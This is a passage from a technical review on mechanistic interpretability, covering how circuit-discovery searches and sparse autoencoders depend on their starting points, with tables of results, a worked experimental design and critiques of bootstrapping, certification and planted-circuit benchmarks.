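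The two studies therefore answer different questions. Makou and colleagues changed the words but kept the method fixed, and they chose settings that gave reasonably faithful circuits. Mahale changed the method and included every circuit that passed a threshold, even poor ones. Running the transfer test on the more accurate of Mahale's circuits could show whether the choice of method leads to a different mechanism.

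### Components or neurons?

Whether circuits agree also depends on the units they are made of. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compares circuits made of whole components with circuits made of individual MLP neurons, in five models from three families. The component circuits contained much the same parts from one example of a task to the next, but they were not specific to the task, because circuits for different tasks contained largely the same MLPs. Neuron circuits were specific to their tasks but varied between examples.

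The claim that a task has one mechanism may thus be true of components only because a list of components leaves out what distinguishes one task from another. Makou and colleagues saw a related effect when they kept all the outgoing edges of every component in the common core, not just the edges ACDC had selected. The core's accuracy rose by 22 to 85 percentage points, which would hide most of the differences between circuits.

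*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) tested every subset of a small group of neurons. Each question required two facts. To answer "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", for example, a model has to identify Simba before it can answer "Scar". Yavuz used three language models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters and selected 12 MLP neurons for each question. Yavuz then replaced those neurons' activations with their activations on a simpler question, such as who the main character is. In 28 of 32 cases, the model came to prefer the intermediate answer, such as Simba, to the correct one. Replacing the activations of 12 random neurons never had this effect.

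Yavuz then tried all 4,096 subsets of each group. A few neurons were usually enough to change the answer, and in 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each do so. Such pairs existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the correct answer led by less than 4 logits, but in only 4 of the 13 where it led by more. This difference is only suggestive, because Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the results and the cases on either side of it involved different questions.

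This pattern could arise even if the subsets share one mechanism, because the neurons' effects were nearly additive. Suppose each of the 12 neurons lowers the correct answer's lead by 1 logit. If the lead is 5 logits, any six neurons can reverse it, so the group can be split into two halves that each do so. If the lead is 7 logits, reversing it takes eight neurons, and any two sets of eight share at least four. Separate subsets may therefore be parts of the same cumulative effect, so their existence is weak evidence for separate mechanisms.

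The near-additivity gives some support to the formula in Chen and colleagues' proof, but only for 12 neurons at the last position in the prompt. Even with so few neurons, a subset's effect was on average about a fifth smaller than the sum of its neurons' separate effects.

Changing an answer by altering neurons also does not show that those neurons carry its content. Yavuz substituted activations from an unrelated two-step question, and this still removed most of the correct answer's lead, so part of the effect was disruption. In a separate test on capital cities, setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the lead by 27 per cent, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. Yet replacing the selected neurons' activations with their values from questions about other capitals changed nothing, because these values were nearly the same for every question. The answer depended partly on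 the neurons being active, but there was no sign that they held information about a particular city. A search that used zero ablation could therefore include them in a circuit for the task, while one that used interchange ablation would probably leave them out.

### Backup heads and parallel mechanisms

Some parts of a network can perform a task but normally don't. When Kevin Wang and colleagues studied IOI by hand, they found name-mover heads, which copy the correct name to the output, and backup heads, which were largely inactive until the researchers ablated the main ones and then did much of the copying. McGrath and colleagues described a similar effect in 2023 and called it the Hydra effect.

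A parallel mechanism, by contrast, contributes all the time. Suppose a head adds 2 logits to the correct answer after a researcher ablates the main name movers. If it also added 2 logits before the ablation, it was working in parallel with them. If it added only 0.1, it was a backup. Performance after the ablation can be the same in both cases, so the researcher also has to measure what the head does in the intact network.

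This matters because circuit searches test a circuit by ablating everything outside it. A search could leave out the main heads, activate the backups by ablating those heads, and return a faithful circuit whose parts do very little in normal operation. It would then have missed the mechanism the model normally uses. The same problem weakens Chen and colleagues' claim that their alternative circuits are not backups, because their evidence is that the circuits work under zero ablation, which could itself activate a backup.

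A warm start might help here. An attribution score depends on how much the signal on an edge changes between the original prompt and the corrupted one. The output of an inactive backup should hardly change, so its edges should get low scores, and a search that starts from the scores would tend to leave it out. But an edge in a parallel mechanism can also get a low score, as both edges did in the two-edge example, because its gradient is close to zero even if its signal changes a lot. To tell whether a low-scoring edge is idle or has a working duplicate, a researcher therefore needs to look at the change and the gradient separately.

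## Do sparse autoencoders depend on their starting point too?

Some circuits, like those in CircuitSteer, are made of features from sparse autoencoders (SAEs) instead of attention heads, MLPs or neurons. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers train an SAE to rewrite a network's activations in units that are easier to interpret. From an activation vector $x$ at one place in the network, an SAE computes

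$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Training brings $\hat{x}$ close to $x$ while keeping most entries of $z$ at zero. Each column of the decoder $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a learned direction, and the corresponding entry of $z$ is the amount of that direction in $x$. Researchers call each direction, together with its activations, a feature. One feature might be active on surnames and another on the phrase "no longer".

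Training an SAE is itself a nonconvex search, which finishes before the circuit search begins. The SAE's starting point can therefore affect the features a researcher uses to describe the mechanism. That starting point is usually random. In the default recipe of *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the decoder directions start as random unit vectors, the encoder starts as the decoder's transpose, and the seed that sets these weights also sets the order of the training data.

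### The same data, different features

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on the sixth MLP of Pythia-160M. Both saw the same data in the same order and differed only in their initial weights. Since features have no natural order, the researchers matched them with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They did this once with the encoder weights and once with the decoder weights. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

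By this test, the two SAEs shared 42 per cent of their features. For SAEs with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 per cent. On the overlap measure used for circuits, these figures are equivalent to 0.27 and 0.18, about as low as for DiscoGP circuits from different seeds. But almost none of the agreement is due to chance, because in Pythia's 768 dimensions, the best match for a random direction among 32,768 others would have a cosine similarity of only about 0.15.

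With nine seeds, about 35 per cent of an SAE's features still appeared in no other run. Some of these features were easy to interpret, such as one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A researcher who trains one SAE will therefore miss some meaningful features. Agreement between runs fell when the SAEs had more features or used more of them at once, and rose with longer training. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences to the many local optima of the loss, and conclude that SAE features are a useful way to divide up activations rather than a list of what the network "truly" uses.

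Earlier results had suggested less dependence on the seed. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, judged their training runs on GPT-2 small robust to the seed, based on two seeds at several layers and sparsity levels. Changing the seed also changed the data. Runs can perform equally well with different features, so they also compared the decoder directions at one layer. Ordinary SAEs, which reconstruct the activations at their own layer, learned similar features from both seeds. SAEs trained only to preserve the network's final output learned quite different ones. When the loss also required later layers to keep their original activations, the features were again similar. As with edge masks, the result depended more on the starting point when the loss checked less of the network's behaviour.

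The type of SAE may explain part of the disagreement. Braun and colleagues used ReLU SAEs, which set negative values to zero and are trained with a penalty on the total activation. Paulo and Belrose mostly used TopK SAEs, which keep the $k$ largest values and set the rest to zero. When they compared the two types, ReLU SAEs agreed more across seeds, even at similar sparsity. But Brzozowski and Chung (2026) note in *Ablating Archetypes* that a 2025 study by Song and colleagues found TopK SAEs more consistent, and that differences in the number of dead features, which never activate, may be partly responsible.

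### Which features come back

An average doesn't tell a researcher which features to trust. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, therefore trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, and changed only the initial weights. They took one SAE as a reference and measured how often each of its features reappeared in the other $N = 95$:

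$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\Big\{\max_j \cos\big(e_i^{(0)}, e_j^{(k)}\big) \ge 0.7\Big\}.$$

Here $e_i^{(0)}$ is the decoder direction of feature $i$ in the reference SAE, and $e_j^{(k)}$ is that of feature $j$ in SAE $k$. A feature counts as stable if it reappears in at least 95 per cent of runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5 per cent. About 52 per cent of features were stable and 10 per cent unstable, and the average reappearance rate was 0.75. This test is more lenient than Paulo and Belrose's because it doesn't use the encoder. The SAEs were also half the size of theirs.

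Gerasimov and colleagues tested which features mattered by deleting some and measuring the effect on reconstruction and on GPT-2's next-word predictions. Stable features were active more often, on an average of 0.44 per cent of tokens compared with 0.18 per cent for unstable ones, so the researchers deleted four unstable features for every stable one. This more than offset the difference in activity, but deleting the stable features still worsened both reconstruction and prediction far more.

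This is expected, because training does little to correct a feature that came from the starting point if changing it would hardly affect the loss. The unstable features were also more superficial. Automatic descriptions mentioned a "substring" for 39 per cent of unstable features and 11 per cent of stable ones, while they mentioned a "phrase" for 4 per cent of unstable features and 32 per cent of stable ones. A circuit that runs through a rare spelling feature is therefore more likely to depend on the SAE's seed.

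Longer training helped only up to a point, with the unstable share levelling off at about 8 per cent after ten billion tokens. The type of SAE made a larger difference:

| SAE type | Active features per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |

JumpReLU learns a separate activation threshold for each feature. These results support Paulo and Belrose's finding on ReLU, but the ReLU SAE's stability came with the worst reconstruction of the activations.

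Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Few of the features were stable across seeds, although automatic descriptions of them could still score highly. Checking several seeds can therefore expose features that only look meaningful.

### One subspace, several sets of features

Two SAEs can share no features and still reconstruct the same activations. Suppose some activations lie in a plane. One SAE learns three features in it, at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another learns three at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Every point in the plane lies between two neighbouring directions of either set, so each SAE can reconstruct it exactly with at most two active features. But the closest features across the two SAEs have a cosine similarity of 0.5, so a threshold of 0.7 would count none as shared.

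Gerasimov and colleagues tested this idea on artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty features pointed in general directions and 20 lay in one plane, and each data point was the sum of eight features. TopK SAEs found the 80 almost perfectly from every seed, but the reappearance rate for the other 20 was only about 0.25. The features learned for those 20 still occupied a lower-dimensional region, which was more similar across seeds than expected by chance.

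However, the SAEs probably recovered the plane only roughly. If each SAE had learned just three evenly spaced features in the plane, at a random rotation, a given direction in the plane would have had a match above 0.7 about 76 per cent of the time. The actual rate of 25 per cent suggests that many of the learned features pointed partly out of the plane.

In GPT-2, the unstable features had an effective dimension of 59 to 65 per cent of the full 768, against about 80 per cent for stable ones. The main directions of one SAE's unstable features accounted for another SAE's unstable features almost as well as for its own. This fits the idea that SAEs with different starting points learn different features within a shared subspace. But 60 per cent of 768 is about 460 dimensions, and SAEs trained on the same activations would share the most important directions anyway. Gerasimov and colleagues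 accept that other causes may produce some of the instability.

### What becomes convex, and what stays stuck

Tang and colleagues prove that the loss of an SAE is *piecewise biconvex*. They assume that each activation is a sparse sum of true features, and they simplify the loss by considering one true feature at a time. If the activation pattern (which true features switch on which SAE neurons) is fixed, the loss is convex in either the encoder or the decoder when the other is also held fixed.

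The reason is that a fixed pattern makes the encoder linear, so the reconstruction depends on the product of two matrices. With one decoder weight $d$ and one encoder weight $e$, the loss might be $(1-de)^2$. If $d$ is fixed at 2, the loss curves upward in both directions from its minimum at $e = 0.5$. If both weights can vary, the points $(2, 0.5)$ and $(0.5, 2)$ have zero loss, but the point halfway between them has a loss of about 0.32.

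Each activation pattern has its own region of the loss landscape, and training may settle in the wrong one. In Tang and colleagues' example, the true features are $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and the SAE has two neurons, of which only the more active may fire. Neuron 1 responds equally to both features and decodes each as $(0.5, 0.5)$, while neuron 2 never fires. The loss is 1, although using one neuron per feature would reduce it to 0. After a slight change, neuron 2 is still weaker than neuron 1, so it still doesn't fire, and adjusting neuron 1 alone can't bring the loss below 1. Training that reaches this solution therefore stays there.

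Tang and colleagues prove that such a *partial minimum* exists for every achievable pattern in which the neurons divide up the features and at least one neuron responds to several. At a partial minimum, changing only the encoder or only the decoder cannot reduce the loss, but changing both might. In the one-weight example, $d = e = 0$ is a partial minimum with a loss of 1, but raising both weights reduces the loss. We therefore can't conclude from the theorem how many of these points would trap gradient descent.

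Even if training avoided every trap, an SAE might not find the true features. If it has more neurons than there are true features, it can reconstruct everything perfectly with directions that match none of those features. Zero reconstruction loss also doesn't make an SAE identifiable. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) calls an SAE identifiable if independent trainings on unlimited data would yield nearly the same features and activations, apart from their order and sign.

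Tang and colleagues test two remedies. The first restarts dead neurons in directions that the SAE reconstructs badly, which lowered the final loss on Llama 3.1 8B. The second, feature anchoring, adds a penalty that keeps some features close to directions chosen in advance. On artificial data with 1,000 true features, anchoring raised a TopK SAE's recovery rate from 84.9 to 87.6 per cent, excluding the anchored features.

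They also tried anchoring on image representations from the model CLIP, whose true features are unknown. They used the average representation of each of 1,000 image classes as a stand-in for a true feature, and anchored 30 of them. Recovery of the class averages rose from 0 to 24 per cent, far more than the anchors alone could account for. But the researchers had decided in advance that class averages were the right kind of feature, and then rewarded the SAE for finding more of them. They didn't compare either remedy across seeds, so these experiments don't show whether either one makes features more reproducible.

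### Starting from data or from another autoencoder

If random starts lead to different features, researchers could give every run the same start, but the runs might then agree because of that shared start. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in its public Gemma Scope collection began from the same seed. They suspect that the shared seed helped another group match features between layers of the Gemma 2 models.

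Archetypal SAEs, which Thomas Fel and colleagues introduced in 2025, use k-means clustering to divide the activations into groups and take the centres of these groups as the initial decoder directions. During training, each direction has to stay close to a weighted average of the centres. Fel and colleagues credited this constraint with making the features more stable.

Brzozowski and Chung separated the constraint from the start. They trained pairs of SAEs on images and on text, and measured the average cosine distance between matched features, where 0 means identical:

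| SAE and starting point | Distance, images | Distance, text |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, random start | 0.433 | 0.200 |
| Archetypal, k-means start | 0.243 | 0.170 |
| Ordinary, same k-means start | 0.068 | 0.112 |

The runs agreed best without the constraint, so the shared start must account for the agreement. These pairs began with identical decoders, at a distance of 0, and training moved them apart, whereas pairs with random starts began far apart and moved closer together. So of the two text results for ordinary SAEs, 0.112 and 0.200, only the second is evidence that the data drew the runs towards a common solution. Brzozowski and Chung call this convergence *stabilization* and use *stability* only for agreement at the end of training.

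When archetypal SAEs also started randomly, the distance to the nearest feature in the other run fell from 0.88 to 0.35 over 50 million tokens, while ordinary SAEs reached 0.17. The k-means start thus made features more alike but showed no sign of making them more reproducible, and it didn't improve reconstruction. The experiments cover only one class of images and one layer of a small language model, and nobody seems to have tested whether centres computed from different samples lead to the same features.

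Gerasimov and colleagues have a better case for starting from other SAEs, because their starting features came from independent runs. They pooled the features of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and started a new SAE from the 16,384 that reappeared most often. After brief training, it explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE and contained far fewer unstable features. An SAE started from the least reproducible features did worse than a randomly started one given the same amount of training. Choosing features that reappear often guarantees much of the new SAE's stability. Training partly undid that stability, as some features drifted towards directions that reappeared less often.

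When researchers know the true features, they can check whether a warm start changes the final result. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) does this for dictionary learning, an older method related to SAEs that alternates between fitting the activations and updating the directions. When dictionary learning started from the decoder of a TopK SAE, its score for recovering the true activations rose from 0.87 to 0.94 within five rounds. With a random start, the score began at 0.30 and took about 50 rounds to reach the same level. On this small artificial problem, the warm start saved time and apparently didn't make the result worse.

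Changing the training method can also make runs agree more, even when they start from different points. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, replace the encoder with a separate optimization for each input. With the decoder fixed, finding the best activations is a convex problem, so its starting point doesn't matter. Across two vision and two language models, matched directions from different seeds had an average cosine similarity of 0.84, about 18 per cent above the average for six kinds of SAE. On artificial data, methods whose runs agreed more also tended to recover more of the ground truth, with a correlation of 0.90.

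Agreement is still an imperfect sign that features are correct. One version of Choi and colleagues' method scored 0.85 on CLIP, but 5,564 of its 12,288 directions were near-duplicates. The full version removed all but one of these and scored 0.78. Percentages can also exaggerate the improvement. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) added a penalty on large weights, and the share of live features common to three seeds rose from under 2 to about 35 per cent. But at one sparsity level the penalty also cut the number of live features from 16,384 to 1,699, so the number of shared features rose from at most about 330 to about 600.

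### Do matched features do the same work?

If a circuit contains an SAE feature, a researcher will want to know whether the corresponding feature from another seed would behave the same way in its place. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this in two vision models. Li removed a feature, separately removed its match from another seed's SAE, and compared the resulting changes in the model's output, $\delta$ and $\delta'$. A pair passed if

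$$\frac{\sum \lVert \delta' - \delta \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert \delta \rVert^2} \le 0.25,$$

where the sums run over a set of test images. Between 12 and 70 per cent of matched pairs passed, depending on the model, the layer and the size of the SAE. No pair passed when Li shuffled the matches or used an SAE whose decoder directions had stayed random.

The usual similarity threshold of 0.7 is too low for this purpose. If two features are equally active on the same parts of an image and their directions have a cosine similarity of $c$, the error at the layer where the researcher removes them is $2(1-c)$. A similarity of 0.7 gives an error of 0.6, but to pass, the pair needs an error of at most 0.25, which means a similarity of at least 0.875. Li's rule for predicting the outcome from the weights alone requires a decoder similarity of 0.96 and an encoder similarity of 0.71, and it was wrong for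 at most 3.4 per cent of pairs in any setting. Two SAEs that share 42 per cent of their features by the 0.7 standard may therefore share far fewer that a researcher could exchange without changing what the circuit does.

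## How can a researcher tell a discovery from an inherited prior?

If a warm-started circuit overlaps heavily with its initial scores, the scores may have been right, or training may have failed to correct them. To find out which, a researcher has to run the same search from starting points that don't contain the scores and see whether it finds the same edges. The experiment proposed here combines controls that other researchers have used separately.

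### Four starts for the same search

The researcher freezes one trained network, chooses one task and computes EAP-IG scores once. Edge pruning then starts from four kinds of mask:

| Start | How to make it | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Score-based | Convert EAP-IG scores to initial values of $\log\alpha$, as Mondorf and colleagues do | The warm start itself |
| Random | Draw edge pruning's usual random values | What the search finds without the scores |
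| Shuffled | Reassign the score-based values at random within each layer | Whether the size and spread of the values matter, apart from the ranking |
| Reversed | Give each layer's highest value to its lowest-ranked edge, and so on | Whether training can overturn a bad prior |

The shuffled start plays the same role as the shuffled weight sizes that Zhang and colleagues used for their expert masks.

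All runs use the same loss, ablation, prompts, sparsity schedule and number of steps. Tuning the learning rate only on score-based runs puts the other starts at a disadvantage, so each start should get the same number of tuning trials.

The initial mask and the noise in each training step need separate seeds. The researcher should use the same ten noise seeds for every kind of start, and draw a new mask for each run that starts from a random or shuffled one. The resulting 40 runs would take about 31 hours on one GPU at the speed Bhaskar and colleagues reported for 200 IOI examples.

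After each run, the researcher ranks the edges by their final mask values and keeps exactly $k$ of them. Otherwise, one starting point might look better only because its circuits were larger.

### Separating agreement from inheritance

The researcher first compares the circuits' final losses, using KL divergence on new prompts, and then measures how much each circuit overlaps with its starting point. Let $S$ be the $k$ edges with the highest values in the score-based mask. If this ranking of edges is correct, the overlap with $S$ would be high even if training could easily have overturned the ranking, so the overlap needs a baseline.

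Random starts provide one. These runs never receive the scores, so any overlap with $S$ beyond chance reflects agreement between EAP-IG and mask learning. The effect of the start is the difference

$$I = |C_{\text{score}} \cap S| - |C_{\text{random}} \cap S|,$$

where $C_{\text{score}}$ and $C_{\text{random}}$ are finished circuits from the two kinds of start, and both terms are averages over runs.

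A researcher can use shuffled starts to measure how much the search retains arbitrary starting values. The researcher compares each finished circuit's overlap with its own shuffled start to its overlap with the starts of the other shuffled runs. Because the shuffled starts contain no information about which edges matter, any difference between the two overlaps comes from the search retaining its starting values.

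The researcher also needs to compare the finished circuits with one another, both within each kind of start and between kinds. If the start has no lasting effect, a circuit from a score-based start should resemble one from a random start as closely as two circuits from random starts resemble each other.

### A worked case with invented numbers

Suppose the researcher keeps 400 edges of GPT-2 small, a size at which chance overlap is about five edges. The invented averages are:

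| Start | KL divergence | Edges shared with own start | Edges shared with $S$ | Edges shared with a random-start circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score-based | 0.20 | 290 | 290 | 200 |
| Random | 0.20 | 6 | 170 | 260 |
| Shuffled | 0.20 | 30 | 165 | 255 |
| Reversed | 0.24 | 6 | 110 | 215 |

The score-based circuits contain 290 of the 400 top-ranked edges, and the random-start circuits contain 170 of them, so $I = 120$. These 120 additional edges come from the start and did not lower the loss, which makes the overlap of 290 weaker support for EAP-IG than it appears.

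The score-based circuits also share 200 edges with a random-start circuit (IoU 0.33), while two random-start circuits share 260 (IoU 0.48). The researcher should report that the search found an equally good alternative and that the scores influenced which one it found. Describing all 290 edges as independent confirmation of EAP-IG would be wrong.

The shuffled runs kept only 30 edges from their own starts, so these starting values did not simply freeze the mask. They mattered mostly when they favoured edges that were useful but replaceable, as in the two-edge example. The reversed runs had a higher loss and found 60 fewer of the top-ranked edges than the random runs. Training the reversed runs three times as long would help show whether they needed more time or had settled in a worse minimum.

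### What other results would mean

If all four starts gave equal losses and equally similar circuits, the start would have no detectable effect, and a warm start would at most save time. The circuits could still share an error, because every run uses the same loss, ablation and prompts.

If score-based starts reached a lower loss than both random and shuffled starts, that would mean the ranking had led the search to a better minimum. If shuffled starts did just as well as score-based ones, the improvement would come from the size and spread of the values. If score-based starts did worse than random ones, the scores would have led the search to a worse minimum.

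If different circuits have equal losses, a researcher can't use the loss to choose between them, or to tell whether the network has several mechanisms or one mechanism with several descriptions. The transfer tests of Makou and colleagues could help to distinguish these two cases, and a researcher could use a repulsion penalty to search for alternatives that none of the four starts reached.

If a search fails from a reversed start but succeeds from a random one, then low starting values can keep useful edges out of the circuit. A researcher therefore shouldn't assume that an edge is unimportant just because a warm-started search left it out.

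*A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) makes this kind of comparison in neighbouring work by varying the start of a greedy search for the image regions behind a classifier's decision. Its main faithfulness score improved when the search started from a set found by a separate discrete search, but not when it started from random regions or from regions chosen by a continuous mask. For language models, *CircuitKIT* (2026) collects thirteen circuit-discovery algorithms and a set of matched baselines in one library, which should make such controls easier to run.

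### When a lower loss is misleading

Comparing losses is useful only if better circuits tend to have lower losses. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* on circuits of equal size. They ran EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and the mask-learning method Edge-SP with 30 seeds each on 14 tasks. They then compared pairs of circuits from the same method, using KL divergence on one set of prompts and the circuits' answers on another.

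On the four tasks that used ordinary language models, the circuit with the better KL score gave worse answers in 13 to 24 per cent of pairs, depending on the method. Most of these reversals were probably small, since the average drop was only 0.9 to 2.0 percentage points. The answer test had 100 prompts, each with three sets of replacement values, so one point is three runs out of 300. Sampling noise could explain many of the reversals.

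The reversals were more serious when the KL score came from zero ablation. For Edge-SP, they occurred in 43 per cent of pairs, with an average loss of 12 points. But the answer test still used values from other prompts, so the result is partly due to different kinds of ablation favouring different circuits.

Geng and colleagues also selected 100 persistent reversals and restored some of the network's original signals outside the circuits. In 96 cases, they found a restoration that made KL divergence favour the circuit with better answers, and it also worked on new prompts. They tried up to 50 restorations per case, so the high success rate doesn't mean that a typical restoration works, but the results show that the choice between two circuits can depend on what replaces the missing edges. A comparison of starting points should therefore use more than one kind of ablation and treat small differences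 in loss as ties.

### Bootstrapping and integer programming

Other safeguards try to improve the scores or how a method selects edges from them. *Improving Circuit Faithfulness via Better Edge Selection* (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025) reports that EAP-IG can give an edge a positive score on one sample of prompts and a negative score on another. This happened to 9.1 per cent of edges for IOI on GPT-2 across ten samples, excluding edges with average scores near zero.

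Their remedy is to draw ten bootstrap samples, score every edge on each, and compute the interval

$$\mu_e \pm 1.96\,\frac{\sigma_e}{\sqrt{10}},$$

where $\mu_e$ and $\sigma_e$ are the mean and standard deviation of the edge's ten scores. They keep an edge only if the whole interval lies beyond a threshold on the positive or negative side.

This interval is too narrow to measure uncertainty about the prompts. The standard deviation across bootstrap samples already estimates the standard error of the score, so dividing by $\sqrt{10}$ makes the score look more certain than it is. If an edge has a mean score of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 1, the formula gives an interval from about 0.2 to 1.4. Without the division, the interval would run from about $-1.2$ to 2.8 and include both negative and positive scores. Drawing more bootstrap samples would shrink the published interval further, even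 with no new prompts.

The filter also had mixed effects on faithfulness. On the validation data, it raised CPR in all six combinations of model and task, but for IOI on GPT-2 it worsened CMD from 0.041 to 0.097. Edges with uncertain scores may still contribute to the network's behaviour, so removing them can make the circuit less faithful.

Nikankin and colleagues also replaced greedy edge selection with integer programming. If $a_e$ is an edge's score and $x_e$ is 1 when the circuit includes it, the program finds the connected circuit that maximizes

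$$\sum_e a_e x_e \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_e x_e \le k .$$

A solver that completes this calculation finds the highest possible total, so its result depends entirely on the scores and not on a starting circuit, except where there are ties. In early experiments, the solver reached much higher totals than the greedy method, but faithfulness barely improved. The researchers suggest that the scores differ from the edges' true importance, in which case better optimization only makes the circuit match the prior more closely.

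Bootstrapping can reveal scores that change with the prompts, and integer programming can rule out a poor selection procedure. Neither can detect an error that EAP-IG repeats in every sample. Conductance-based EAP may remove some of these errors, but it changes the scores themselves.

### Certified Circuits: voting on each edge

*Certified Circuits* applies a stricter version of resampling to any circuit-discovery method. It deletes each example from the dataset with probability $p_{\text{del}}$, runs the method on what remains, and repeats this 1,000 times. If the method includes a component in more than a share $\tau$ of the runs, the component goes into the circuit. If the method excludes it in more than that share, it stays out. Otherwise the procedure abstains, which also leaves the component out. (The decisions use confidence bounds to allow for the limited number of runs.)

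The paper's theorem promises that each certified decision will stay the same if someone adds, deletes or replaces up to

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p_{\text{del}}} \right\rfloor$$

examples. With $\tau = 0.95$ and $p_{\text{del}} = 0.6$, the usual settings for images, $r$ is 1.

The published proof supports a weaker guarantee, that a majority of runs will still agree with the decision. Suppose the method includes an edge in 96 per cent of runs, and someone adds a prompt that makes the method drop the edge whenever the prompt is present. The prompt survives deletion 40 per cent of the time, so the edge's share falls to $0.96 \times 0.6 = 57.6$ per cent. This is still a majority, but it is below the 95 per cent threshold, so adding one prompt removes the edge from the circuit.

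The certified circuits were smaller than those found by the underlying methods. On IOI, certification with EAP-IG needed 12.9 per cent of GPT-2 small's edges to reach full accuracy, compared with 30 per cent for EAP-IG alone. On ImageNet, the researchers repeated the procedure with 40 seeds for each of 100 image classes and found an average overlap of 0.97.

This high overlap is not very surprising, because the seeds changed only which examples were deleted and each circuit already combined 1,000 deletions. If a component is included 95 per cent of the time, the standard error of that share is about 0.7 percentage points, so only components very close to the cut-off are likely to enter or leave the circuit when the seed changes.

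Stability also does not protect against bias, because a method that makes the same mistake on every subset of the data gets unanimous votes. In the two-edge example, EAP would score both edges at zero every time, so certification would exclude both.

For two of the three language tasks, the main tests used $p_{\text{del}} = 0.99$ with 100 prompts. Each run therefore keeps one prompt on average, and about 37 per cent of runs keep none. Unless the program redraws these empty datasets, their votes can reflect only its default behaviour. Certifying a warm-started search would raise a similar problem if the initial scores came from a fixed source, because every vote would share the same prior.

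### Rescoring after every cut

*Circuit Condensation* addresses edge scores that become outdated as the circuit shrinks. It ranks the open edges with EAP-IG, proposes removing the lowest-scoring 30 per cent, and trains an adapter to restore the network's original outputs. If accuracy and general language ability stay within set limits, it accepts the cut and rescores the remaining edges. Otherwise, it reverts and tries a smaller cut.

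The two-edge example shows why rescoring can help. When both edges are open, path-averaged gradients give each a score of size 1/2. After the method removes one edge, the other's score rises to 1, because the network now depends on it. A ranking computed only at the start would miss this change. But rescoring cannot bring back the removed edge, so the early scores still act as a hard prior.

The published results suggest that rescoring helps only a little by itself. When the researchers ran the procedure with the network's weights frozen, the circuits were on average about 9 per cent smaller than those from a single EAP-IG ranking. With the adapter, they were about one-eighth the size of the single-ranking circuits. But these circuits describe the retrained network, which is similar but not identical to the original. The two networks chose the same answer on a median of 96.5 per cent of test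 prompts, and the retrained network's perplexity on ordinary text was 9 per cent higher.

The researchers also ran the ranking in reverse, removing the highest-scoring edges first. The procedure accepted no cuts and returned the full graph. This shows that the scores contain useful information, but the test is harsher than starting mask learning from reversed scores, because mask training can reopen edges.

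In another test, they used EAP-IG to select a circuit from the original network. It contained a median of 100 per cent of the condensed circuit's edges, compared with 8 per cent for random edges. They conclude that condensation concentrates the behaviour in edges that already mattered. That is plausible, but the pruning also used EAP-IG rankings, so the overlap could be high because retraining moved the behaviour into whichever edges those rankings kept.

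### Networks with a planted mechanism

Researchers cannot use these safeguards to check a circuit against the correct answer, because nobody knows the true mechanism of an ordinary network. They can instead build networks whose mechanisms they know. Tracr, which David Lindner and colleagues introduced in 2023, compiles a short program into the weights of a transformer.

Bhaskar and colleagues tested edge pruning on two Tracr models: a two-layer model that calculates what fraction of the symbols so far are x's, and a three-layer model that reverses a list. Edge pruning recovered both circuits perfectly, so mask learning can find a mechanism built into the model without a warm start.

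However, compiled transformers are unusually easy to analyse. Most of their weights and activations are zero, as Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench*. Bhaskar and colleagues used zero ablation for this test, so removing an edge that carries zero has no effect. The models probably also contain few duplicate routes that searches from different starting points could find.

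Gupta and colleagues therefore trained 86 transformers that were more realistic and had known circuits. During training, they replaced a component's activation with its value on another input, made the same change in the intended program, and required the transformer to give the program's new output. They also replaced activations outside the intended circuit and penalized the transformer if its answer changed. Without this penalty, a transformer could match the program while components outside the circuit still affected its output.

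The resulting weights look much more like those of ordinarily trained transformers, and ACDC behaves more similarly on the two kinds of model. On 16 of the models, ACDC and EAP-IG were statistically indistinguishable at identifying planted edges, while plain EAP did poorly. Gupta and colleagues found very small gradients in these models, which may explain why EAP did worse. A search warm-started from EAP could therefore have a much worse prior than one warm-started from EAP-IG.

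The planted circuits are an imperfect answer key, because some components outside them still affect the output under zero ablation. The models are also very small, each is trained on one task, and their training discourages backup routes. A search may therefore seem less dependent on its starting point in these models than it would in a language model.

*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) ran EAP-IG three times on each of 16 InterpBench models, changing the seed and prompts. On average, EAP-IG missed 1.65 planted edges per model and added 0.54 that didn't belong. On 11 of the models, it made the same number of errors in all three trials. The errors might have involved different edges each time, but a researcher who only repeated EAP-IG would probably have had little warning of them.

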